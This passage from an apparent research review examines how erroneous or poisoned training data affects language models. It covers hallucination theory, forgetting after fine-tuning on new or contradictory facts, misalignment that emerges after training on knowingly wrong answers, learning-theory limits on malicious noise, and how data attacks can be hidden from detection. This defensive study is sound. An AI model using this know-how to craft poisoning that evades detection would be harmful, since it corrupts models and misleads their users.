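| Each names a different invented person | 27.3% | It makes up more people and dates when writing freely |
| Each contradicts the only true date for a real person | 9.1% | It gives wrong dates for many of those people |
| All repeat one wrong date for one celebrity | 18.2% | It learns that wrong date |

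The second case would harm answers about real people the most, yet the one-off share would fall by more than half because each of those people appears twice. If the model matched the frequencies in its training data, it would give their true dates only half the time. In Kalai and Vempala's original count, each pairing of a person and a date is a separate fact, so the one-off share would rise to 27.3%.

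The third case shows another gap. As Das and Srivastava point out, Kalai and Vempala's framework has no independent notion of truth. Under it, a statement is a fact if it can occur in the source of the training data. Repeating a planted falsehood would therefore not count as hallucination, just as it would not under the *HalluLens* definition, so such errors are in addition to the minimum the formula gives.

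Random tokens barely affect the calculation, because they don't form plausible statements that a model could confuse with facts. They could still matter indirectly if they kept the model from learning or worsened its calibration.

Readable but useless facts fit the theory much better. Allen-Zhu and Li's junk biographies, for example, would directly raise the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. The theory predicts that a model trained on them would invent more biographies, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this.

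## How learning new or false facts damages other answers

Bad data can damage a model's answers to questions the data didn't cover. Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it less accurate on facts it already knew, even when the new facts are true. This mainly affects facts about subjects similar to the new ones, and developers can prevent most of the damage. Facts that contradict what a model has learned seem to do more harm than merely new ones, although the only direct comparison used small, old models. Training a model on answers it can recognise as wrong can also make it give harmful or dishonest answers on unrelated subjects. This is a different problem from hallucination.

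### True facts that the model did not know

Much of this research follows an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked the model questions such as where a person was born or who founded a company, and sorted the facts by how reliably it answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying the share of facts it did not know.

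The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions was usually highest after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. The unknown examples lowered accuracy later in training, as the model memorised them.

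The table shows accuracy in percent on questions that the model had always answered correctly before fine-tuning. Each row is a separate model, fine-tuned on only one kind of fact.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | At the best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model always knew the answer | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Model's first choice was sometimes right | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Model was right only in some random samples | 95.0 | 73.5 |
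| Model never gave the right answer | 95.6 | 55.8 |

In mixed training sets, the harm grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts that the model had learned. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If U rises by 10 percentage points, accuracy drops by about 0.8 percentage points. The overall accuracy is low partly because the answers to a third of the test questions were unknown to the model before this training.

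Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on question types that were absent from the fine-tuning data, compared with up to 14 points on types that were included. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge did not support.

Replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented most of the decline. When half the training questions were unknown, the accuracy of the model trained on the original answers fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training. At both points, the model trained to say "I don't know" was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, but it answered only 59% of all questions at the first point and 56% at the second. At the best stopping point, it answered about 36% of all questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% for the other model.

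### New facts cause the loss, and fine-tuning alone does not

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models to separate the effect of the new facts from that of fine-tuning. When they trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on their mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. In two models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, learning the unknown facts lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points.

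Accuracy fell more, by 18 to 21 points, on facts that the models recalled less reliably. However, for facts that the 1.5-billion-parameter model recalled only occasionally, training only on facts it recalled reliably cut accuracy from about 16% to 5%, while training on the full mixture left it at about 14%. Leaving out unfamiliar facts therefore protects the facts a model recalls reliably but may suppress those it recalls only occasionally.

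Other experiments found that new facts displace old ones. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested a model on the identifiers that biologists use for terms describing gene functions. The model had learned 43 of these before fine-tuning and lost 24 of them during it. It lost the terms left out of the training data faster than those included. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damaged what it had learned about others in pretraining, while it learned the new facts slowly. Mixing old facts back into the training data helped only partly.

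### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for the loss. One is the answering habit that Gekhman and colleagues proposed, in which case unknown facts should do similar harm whatever they are about. Another is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts push out old ones. In that case, the loss should grow with the number of new facts and affect all subjects.

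The remaining explanation is interference between similar subjects. A model represents similar things in similar ways, so training it on a new or false fact about one city may alter its answers about another. If so, the harm should depend on how closely the new subjects resemble the old ones.

To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names combining parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets used the same questions, countries and training method, and the model learned all the new facts in each.

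Training on a million new facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. Random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale from a thousand facts to a million. This difference is evidence against the other two explanations, because both sets taught the model to answer questions whose answers it could not have known, and both gave it the same number of facts to store.

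The researchers then made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two fragments of the realistic names with pieces of random identifiers. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the new names and of real cities before fine-tuning. A value of 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

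| New names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two fragments replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one fragment replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The answers mattered much less than the names. Replacing the countries with invented ones or random labels hardly changed the damage.

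### A simple model of interference

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links each subject to an answer. Suppose it knows that Milan is in Italy and then learns that Bergadena is in Greece. A training step on Bergadena also changes the score of "Greece" as an answer about Milan:

change in score = learning rate × push towards the new answer × overlap

Overlap measures how similar the representations of Bergadena and Milan are. The model forgets the fact about Milan when the score of some other country exceeds that of Italy. One new fact rarely does this, but the effects of many accumulate. If M is the number of new facts, the chance of forgetting rises with

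learning rate × √(M × average squared overlap)

and falls with the model's original margin in favour of Italy. This is consistent with the heavier losses among facts that the models knew only partly, since their margins were presumably smaller.

The formula cannot be applied directly to the similarities in the table. A million random identifiers at a similarity of 0.45 would have a total squared overlap of at least 200,000, while 10,000 realistic names could not exceed 10,000. The identifiers should then have done more harm, but they did less (about 4 points, against 10.3 for the names). This may be because all representations in a language model share a common component, which raises the measured similarity without causing interference. The researchers describe their account as qualitative and use it only to predict which conditions do more damage.

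The experiment also does not rule out that the model picked up a habit of inventing answers. It covered one type of question and tested only facts the model had known, so it could detect lost knowledge but not a greater tendency to invent answers about things the model had never known. Either lost knowledge or this habit could explain the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found on types of question the model was not trained on, because the people, places and works in those questions may still resemble the ones in the training data.

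Because of interference, false statements about realistic people and places will probably damage a model's other answers more than statements about meaningless strings. The pretraining experiments with random tokens are consistent with this, since gibberish that stayed separate from ordinary text also did little harm.

### Protecting old facts during fine-tuning

A developer who does not need the model to learn new facts can restrict which parameters change during training. A language model alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of its factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It learned the question format but almost none of the unknown facts, and it kept nearly all the old ones.

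Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while limiting the damage. The researchers first trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy. They then trained it on the full mixture, with a penalty whenever its predicted probabilities moved away from those of the copy:

total loss = next-token loss + λ × difference from the copy's predictions

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares these methods with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and with a standard penalty on changes to the parameters themselves.

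| Method | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Penalty on parameter changes | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without unknown facts | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation worked because it preserved the model's probabilities for plausible alternatives. In a test with invented places, applying the penalty only to the copy's 76 most probable tokens reduced the fall in accuracy from about 10 points to 3. Applying it to 76 random tokens did not help.

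Training only the attention layers was less dependable. In the larger models, it prevented forgetting only when the researchers restricted training further, to a single component of those layers. Self-distillation still removed about 80% of the loss in these models.

The researchers also tested the methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions in which facts appear only incidentally. Ordinary fine-tuning left factual accuracy 7.4 points below the highest accuracy any run reached, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. However, ordinary fine-tuning ended only 2.6 points below the original model. The test had 229 questions, so one point is about two questions.

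Self-distillation protects a model's other answers while it learns from the training data, but the model would presumably still learn a false fact as readily as a true one. Self-distillation might also make poisoned data harder to notice, because the model's other answers would be less damaged.

### Realistic instruction data

Most fine-tuning examples are long answers that mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested whether removing the unfamiliar claims makes a model more accurate. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a collection written by volunteers.

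Their method, Recall Rewrite, has several steps:

- Another AI model splits each answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
- The base model answers every question twice, without seeing the original text.
- A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it.
- The other AI model rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

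Becker and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models to describe 500 varied subjects and write biographies of 500 people, then checked the factual claims against web pages or Wikipedia. About 79% of the claims passed.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Varied subjects: claims supported | 76.6% | 84.2% |
| Varied subjects: number of supported claims | 8,059 | 6,157 |
| Varied subjects: refusals | 2 | 55 |
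| Biographies: claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Biographies: number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Biographies: refusals | 4 | 252 |

These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 2,460 to 1,160 for the varied subjects and from about 9,000 to 2,000 for the biographies. Much of the improvement came from the new model declining to answer. Almost all of its refusals were about subjects on which the ordinary model made things up, but it also refused some questions about well-known subjects.

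The rewritten training data included refusals, which alone could have caused this caution. So in another experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the number of refusals at 302 and changed only the share of known claims among the factual claims in the other 1,777 answers.

| Known claims in the training answers | Supported claims in biographies | Refusals in biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
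| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Refusals nearly disappeared once half the claims were unknown, although the model had seen the same number of examples of refusing. This supports the idea that the model learns a habit of answering. It is also compatible with the evidence for interference, because Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of known facts, while this experiment largely measured whether a model stays within its knowledge. Going from half to all unknown claims made little difference, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a steady decline. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the average answer length ranged from 12.6 to 16.5 claims across the three training sets.

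Removing the unfamiliar claims had little effect on other abilities. The average score on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction-following and common misconceptions was 68.9% with Recall Rewrite and 69.8% without it. Replacing the volunteers' answers with the base model's own did not improve accuracy. A base model's answers contain falsehoods too, and training on them may reinforce those errors.

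### Facts that contradict earlier ones

The unknown facts in these experiments were mostly true, and the invented places didn't contradict anything the models had already learned. False data often does, so its effects could be worse. The closest comparison of the two in equal amounts is in *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025).

In one experiment, GPT-2 small was trained on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 new facts that conflicted with nothing. It still answered about 93% of the original 2,000 correctly. It was next trained on 1,000 statements that contradicted the 1,000 new facts. Accuracy on the original 2,000 fell to 18%, even though none of the contradictory statements concerned them.

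This is strong evidence that contradictions can damage a small model's other answers, but the two conditions also differed in training. The contradictions came after an extra stage of training, and the model needed about twice as many passes to learn them. Longer training could explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it, because models trained with LoRA, using the same settings for both kinds of fact, learned the contradictions poorly and still forgot the old facts. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with about 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, showed the same tendency.

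The formula from Kaplan and colleagues suggests a possible reason. Training changes a model more when its current prediction is further from the new answer. A model that confidently predicts something else therefore needs a larger correction than one with no firm answer, and more of the unwanted change would reach answers about similar subjects.

Small numbers of contradictions also did great damage. After full fine-tuning on only ten contradictory statements, GPT-2 small answered 11% of the old questions correctly, and after 100 it answered 24%. Clemente and colleagues write that the damage grows with the number of contradictions, but here ten did more damage than 100. The figure for ten statements varied widely between runs. They also ran no matching test with ten harmless new facts, so some of the damage may have come from training repeatedly on so few sentences.

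*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) gives a reason to suspect that repetition contributes to the damage. Training for 24 steps on one repeated sentence changed a model's parameters more than 24 steps on varied examples. The invented facts in the training data conflicted with what the model already knew, and its scores fell on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers interpret the forgetting as lost access to facts that remain in the model, but they did not show that those facts could be recovered.

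*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) compared facts that conflicted with common knowledge, ordinary new facts and randomised ones in an 8-billion-parameter Google model. The model retained the conflicting facts longest during later fine-tuning. Inserting one also affected the model's hallucinations on logically unrelated prompts.

A new fact can contradict what the model learned earlier and still be true, as when a country moves its capital. Nothing in the training process distinguishes such an update from a false statement. These experiments therefore show the damage caused by changing established facts, whether the new facts are true or false.

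### Wrong answers that the model does not believe

A newer and larger model did not show the same collapse. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, and on correct answers for comparison. They sorted the wrong answers into five levels. An answer at the lowest level might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one at the highest might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

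MMLU scores changed little at any level. They dropped modestly after training on some of the trivia sets, but the drop did not grow as the answers became more wrong. This suggests that wrong answers need not erase a large model's general knowledge, although MMLU is multiple-choice and can miss damage to what a model writes.

The researchers found such a gap in the subjects covered by the training data. The models still gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one when new questions came with answers to choose from. When they had to write their own answers to the same questions, those answers were about as wrong as the ones they had been trained on. The damage therefore spread to questions the models had never seen, but the models kept much of the knowledge needed to answer them correctly.

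The models also became misaligned, acting against the intentions of their developers and users. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning a model on harmful material in a narrow field, such as bad medical advice, could make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. The wrong answers here contained nothing harmful, but the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions still rose from 4% after training on the mildest mathematical errors to over 60% after training on the most extreme ones.

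In all four subjects, misalignment was greater when the training answers were less believable to the original model. The correlation was above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But the least believable answers were also the most absurd, so this comparison cannot show that low believability itself caused the misalignment.

To study a more realistic case, the researchers taught the model a false version of one recent event at a time, using 12 events in all. They generated the training answers in two ways:

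- In the instructed version, they told the model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false.
- In the immersive version, they described a world in which the outcome was true, including its consequences.

They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only questions and answers. They then applied a simple classifier to the model's internal activity to estimate how far it still represented the true outcome as true.

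After training on the instructed version, models that retained the truth more strongly were more misaligned, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on the two sets of test questions. The immersive version usually led the model to accept the false outcome, and it caused less misalignment than the instructed version for 11 of the 12 events. Models trained on matched true answers showed the normal rate of misalignment. Content filters could not identify which false version would do more harm.

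Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that asserting something while representing it as false causes the misalignment. The single-event results support this better than the comparison of mild and absurd errors does, because the same false claim had different effects there. They still do not prove it, because the two versions also differed in wording. The experiments fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models with LoRA on questions and answers, so they do not show whether false web pages in pretraining would have this effect.

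Training a model on answers that contradict what it has learned causes a different problem from hallucination. A model hallucinates a birthday because it never learned the date, has lost it, or guesses when it should decline. A model trained this way can retain the correct answers and still give false ones. Its misalignment then appears in replies to questions on other subjects, including questions with no factual answer. Measuring both problems requires separate tests of factual accuracy and harmful behaviour.

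The two can occur together, since Kaplan and colleagues' definition does not depend on what the model still represents internally. But they can also diverge. Slocum and colleagues found that consistent, plausible stories worked best for making a model adopt a false fact, and in the experiments with single events, the immersive stories caused less misalignment than the bare assertions.

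## Whether an attack can in principle be told from ordinary noise

A developer who finds many errors in a corpus may want to know whether the data is worse than expected and whether someone made it worse on purpose. The developer can often answer the first question with statistics, if they know what ordinary data looks like. They cannot answer the second from the text alone, because an attacker and an accident can produce the same text. However, an attack that imitates accidents perfectly can do no more damage than those accidents would.

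### Random errors in the labels

In the classical theory, a program learns a yes-or-no rule from labelled examples. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate this with a customs official who searches every traveller for a while and then forms a rule for recognising smugglers by appearance. Some searches give the wrong result, for example because a smuggler hid the goods well. Angluin and Laird assume that each traveller is mislabelled independently with the same probability η.

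The official can cope with such errors by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest records. The correct rule disagrees only with the mislabelled ones, a share η of the total. A rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers disagrees more often:

disagreement rate = η + d × (1 − 2η)

If η is below one half, every wrong rule has a higher expected disagreement rate than the correct one, and enough examples will reveal the difference. From Angluin and Laird's proof, a sufficient number of examples is

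m = 2 × ln(2N/δ) / (ε × (1 − 2η))²

where N is the number of candidate rules, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The table applies this to 1,000 candidate rules, an acceptable error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure.

| Wrong labels | Disagreement of the correct rule | Disagreement of a rule with 10% error | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 2,100 |
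| 20% | 20% | 26% | 5,900 |
| 40% | 40% | 42% | 53,000 |
| 49% | 49% | 49.2% | 5.3 million |

At a noise rate of 50%, binary labels carry no information. Angluin and Laird show that below 50%, a learner can estimate the noise rate from the examples. However, finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples can take impractically long.

### Errors that an adversary chooses

In 1985, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant replaced the random errors with malicious ones. Each example still has a probability η of being bad, but an adversary who knows the correct rule and has unlimited computing power decides what the bad examples contain. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can then guarantee an error below ε unless

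η < ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error of 10%, the limit is about 9.1%, however much data or computing power the learner has. The proof uses two possible worlds that produce identical data. Suppose that 10% of smugglers and 10% of innocent travellers carry a coloured case. In one world, the smugglers' coloured cases are red and the innocent travellers' are green. In the other, the colours are swapped.

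The adversary fills the bad entries on the list of smugglers with travellers who carry the innocent colour, and the bad entries on the list of innocent travellers with travellers who carry the smugglers' colour. The table shows the list of smugglers when one entry in 11 is bad.

| Entries on the list | Red world, no errors | Red world, with errors | Green world, no errors | Green world, with errors |
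|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red case | 10% | 9.1% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Green case | 0% | 9.1% | 10% | 9.1% |
| No coloured case | 90% | 81.8% | 90% | 81.8% |

The lists of innocent travellers also match, so the official cannot tell which world is real. Any rule will misclassify at least 10% of smugglers or 10% of innocent travellers in one of the two worlds.

Random errors at the same rate would leave the answer clear. In the red world, a random error puts an innocent traveller on the list of smugglers, and only one in ten innocent travellers has a green case. Red cases would make up 9.1% of the list and green ones 0.9%. The two would be equal only if half the labels were wrong. The adversary is stronger because it puts every bad entry where it creates doubt.

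*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares Valiant's "malicious" adversary, who can change only a random selection of examples, with a "nasty" one, who sees the whole dataset and picks which examples to change. If a fraction η of the examples is bad, the lowest error that a learner with a fixed decision rule can guarantee is η/(1 − η) against the malicious adversary and 2η against the nasty one. With 5% bad examples, those errors are 5.3% and 10%.

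Blanc and colleagues found that when a learner must work for every distribution of examples, an efficient method for malicious noise can be converted into one for nasty noise with roughly this loss. When the distribution is fixed, the tolerable amounts of each can differ by an arbitrarily large factor, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. Contradictions help to explain this gap, because if the same example appears with both labels, the malicious adversary must have supplied at least one of them, which gives the learner a clue about the attack. For methods that ignore such pairs, the tolerable amounts differ by at most a factor of about two.

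Keeping a dataset private seems to matter less, and in theory it adds little protection. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) compares adversaries who see the sample with adversaries who must commit to their changes beforehand. A learner can remove the advantage of seeing the sample by collecting more data and training on a random part of it. But the extra data required by the paper's general guarantee grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, which is more than any developer of a large language model could supply.

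### What carries over to language models

The 9.1% limit applies to a yes-or-no rule and a guarantee that must hold in the worst case, so it is not a safety threshold for a training corpus. A language model answers many kinds of question, and most have more than one possible wrong answer. Errors scattered among those wrong answers can together outnumber the correct answer without displacing it.

The construction behind the limit matters more here than the number. The adversary had to match only the true records about coloured cases, a tenth of each list. Frequency matching likewise implies that an attacker has to match only the true statements about the chosen fact.

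Kearns and Li also found much stricter limits when a learner sees only positive examples. For rules that require several features to be present or absent at once, such as "nervous and without luggage", the malicious error rate must stay below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error and n is the number of features to choose from. With 21 features and a target error of 10%, the limit is 0.5%. Even random mislabelling is hard to tolerate with only positive examples. Pretraining loosely resembles this case because web pages rarely label their false statements as false, though the web also contains corrections and arguments against false claims.

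Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, study a model closer to text generation. A learner sees an endless sequence of strings, some of them invalid, and must eventually produce only new, valid ones. They prove that this is possible for every countable collection of candidate languages only if the share of bad examples tends to zero. If the learner must also cover a substantial part of the language, no method works for every collection when bad examples never stop appearing, however rare they become. Such coverage is possible if the share of bad examples tends to zero and simple examples generally come before difficult ones.

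These are also worst-case results about what happens with unlimited data, so they do not imply that a model trained on a corpus with a steady 3% error rate will fail to write valid text.

### The limit on any test

A test for an attack can fail by raising a false alarm on ordinary data or by missing an attack. How well any test can do depends on the total variation distance between ordinary and attacked datasets. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For every test,

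false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

A test amounts to a list of datasets that it will flag. The difference between the probability that an attacked dataset is on the list and the probability that an ordinary one is can be at most the total variation distance between their distributions. If the distance is 0.3, a test with a 5% false alarm rate can catch at most 35% of attacks. *Lecture Notes 27*, from a Carnegie Mellon statistics course, includes a proof that the best possible test achieves a difference equal to this distance.

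The relevant distance is between whole datasets. An attacker who replaces a share α of the documents creates the same kind of mixture that Ru and colleagues analysed, and the distance for a single random document is then at most α. One document therefore provides very little evidence, but the evidence accumulates over many documents. If the normal error rate is 5% and an attack raises it to 6%, a bound in the lecture notes shows that checking about 19,000 independent statements is enough to tell the two rates apart, with at most a 1% chance of error in either direction.

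Such a check would show that the data is worse than expected. To find out whether an attacker is responsible, the developer must compare the attacked data with data in which 6% of the statements are wrong by accident.

### An attack that no test can find

Suppose a collection has 100,000 statements, 100 on each of 1,000 subjects, and 5% are wrong by accident. These errors are independent and equally likely on every subject. An attacker then falsifies about 1,000 of the true statements, in a style similar to the accidental errors, which raises the error rate to 6%. The developer can identify every wrong statement and wants to know whether this is an ordinary collection with a 6% error rate.

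| Where the attacker falsifies statements | Average number wrong per subject | What the best test can do |
|---|---|---|
| At random across all 1,000 subjects | 6 on every subject | No better than chance |
| At random within 500 subjects | 7 on half the subjects, 5 on the others | Usually detect the attack |
| At random within 20 subjects | 55 on the 20 subjects, 5 on the others | Detect the attack almost every time |

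In the first case, the attacked and accidental collections have the same distribution, so the total variation distance is zero. A test that flags 5% of accidental collections will also flag 5% of attacked ones, and the developer could do equally well by flagging 5% of collections at random.

In the second case, no single subject stands out, because seven errors in 100 statements is common by chance. But the counts vary more between subjects than expected by chance. Their variance is about 6.6 instead of 5.6, a difference nearly four times the chance variation in that figure. In the third case, a collection with only accidental errors would almost never contain even one subject with 55 errors.

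In real data, accidental errors also form clusters, because websites copy mistakes from one another and a decoding fault can damage every page on a site. If ordinary collections sometimes contain subjects on which half the statements are wrong, the third pattern is much weaker evidence of an attack.

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, prove a similar impossibility for machines controlled using stored sensor readings. The genuine record of one machine can be identical to the falsified record of another. No detector can then tell the two cases apart from the record alone, even given the number of sensors the attacker has tampered with.

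### The trade-off between harm and concealment

Hiding an attack perfectly also limits the damage it can do. Training a model and checking its answers against known facts is a test of the data, so if no test can separate an attacked collection from an accidental one, models trained on the two must be equally accurate on average. In the example, the attacker who spreads errors evenly can do only as much damage as raising the rate of random errors from 5% to 6%. More generally, if the total variation distance is 0.1, the attack can raise the probability of any bad outcome by at most 10 percentage points.

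Experiments with classifiers also show a trade-off between damage and detectability. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) points out that attackers who choose samples only for maximum damage tend to produce outliers, which even simple defences can remove. *Pick your Poison* (2023) measured the trade-off for backdoors in image classifiers, scoring effectiveness and detectability with a maximum of 1 for each. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 4,000 poisoned images gave an effectiveness of 0.93 and a detectability of 0.96. With 100 poisoned images, detectability fell to 0.57 and effectiveness to 0.03.

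The trade-off between concealment and effectiveness varies between datasets. On the smaller CIFAR-10, five poisoned images gave an effectiveness of 0.69 at almost the same detectability, 0.56. Concealment can also require more poisoned data. In their review, Fendley and colleagues cite backdoor attacks that reached 90% success with 0.145% of the data poisoned when the labels were visibly wrong, but needed 1.5%, about ten times as much, when the labels looked correct.

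Coherent falsehoods are a harder case. They do more damage per sample than random errors, so the trade-off suggests they should be easier to detect, and they are if the developer knows the correct answer. Fifty pages with the same wrong date are much less likely to come from independent slips than fifty pages with different wrong dates.

If the developer does not know the date, agreement makes the falsehood look true, because accurate pages also agree with one another. The developer can spot random errors because they contradict other pages, but can mistake a consistent false story about an obscure subject for an established fact. The trade-off therefore holds when the developer can check the facts, but may reverse when the developer cannot. The mathematical limit on harm still applies, but only because the tests it covers include those that use the correct answers.

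### Tests that nobody can afford

The best possible test may also require too much computation to be practical. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) proposes ranking attacks by how many features of the data a detector must examine together. Detecting a change in how often one feature appears takes little computation. But an attack can change only how often two features occur together, leaving their separate counts the same. The computation needed for detection grows exponentially with the number of features involved. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a detector would need 50,000 counts for single tokens, 2.5 billion for ordered pairs and 125 trillion for ordered triples.

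Backdoors in pretraining data show that an attack can be detectable in principle but hard to detect in practice. The same phrase would almost never come before gibberish in hundreds of documents by accident, so a perfect test would find these documents. But a developer who does not know the phrase has to search for it. If all documents were the same length, a random sample of a million from the training corpus of Souly and colleagues' largest model would have about an 80% chance of including one of the 250 poisoned ones. On its own, that document might look like any other damaged web page.

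Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, ask whether a learner can efficiently check that its data fits a particular noise model. Their method covers rules that divide examples with a straight boundary, and noise in which each label's chance of being wrong stays clearly below one half. If the data passes the check, the learned rule is guaranteed to fit it nearly as well as any rule of that type could. This guarantee holds whatever caused the errors, so passing does not show that they were random.

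The method stops working when the probability of a wrong label reaches one half. Goel and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about hard mathematical problems, no efficient test can then distinguish certain adversarial datasets from datasets with purely random labels, even though the adversarial ones contain a pattern.

### What outside information changes

Every test for an attack needs some assumption about clean data or about the attack. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with features that classifiers learned from ordinary images but that work just like triggers. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label the whole image "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data,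 a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They propose assuming that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model.

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that the data source was once clean. They prove that an effective trigger attack must then leave a detectable difference, and that an efficient test can do better than guessing. The two results are compatible because Khaddaj and colleagues do not assume access to data known to be clean. Esfandiari and colleagues' proof applies to labelled data and to attacks that alter existing examples, while attackers on the web mostly add new documents.

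Protected records can help correct falsified data as well as reveal an attack. Shinohara and colleagues show that a controller can sometimes combine such records with trustworthy new measurements to reconstruct the correct readings. A language model developer could similarly compare new web pages with an archive from before a suspected campaign, though the archive would not help with later events.

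Other evidence concerns how the text came to exist. Each kind can point to an attack, but each also has innocent explanations.

| Information | What might suggest an attack | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted reference set | New text contradicts text known to be accurate | The facts have changed |
| Provenance | A page changed after its author published it | The author corrected or updated it |
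| Timing | False edits cluster just before a scheduled copy of a website | A news event led many people to edit at once |
| Coordination | Apparently separate sites share an owner or wording | Many newspapers printed the same mistaken agency report |

The strength of such evidence depends on how much more probable it is under an attack than under an accident:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before × (probability if attack / probability if accident)

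Suppose 40 pages give the same false date, and experience suggests that about one such case in 1,000 is deliberate. If an attack and accidental copying are equally likely to produce the same text, the text does not change the odds. Now suppose the pages come from accounts created within the same hour, which is 100 times more likely in an attack than in an accident. The odds of an attack rise to about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%, so an accident remains far more likely. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability to about 91%.

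Evidence of coordination does not establish its purpose. One person may have written all 40 pages as a joke, as a test or to damage a model, and the words could be identical in each case. Poison Fountain's purpose, for example, is clear from its website but would not be clear from the faulty code alone.

A developer can remove false pages without knowing why someone wrote them. Intent matters more afterwards, because a faulty text decoder will keep making the same mistake, while an attacker can change tactics once a filter starts to work.

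## What detection methods find in practice

Detection methods catch damaged, badly written or openly harmful text much better than they catch fluent falsehoods. Most filters that run before training measure how a document is written, not whether it is true. Measurements during training can show that a corpus contains too much noise. Tests after training can find wrong answers if they cover the right subjects, and the developer can then try to trace those answers to particular documents.

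### Perplexity and loss filters

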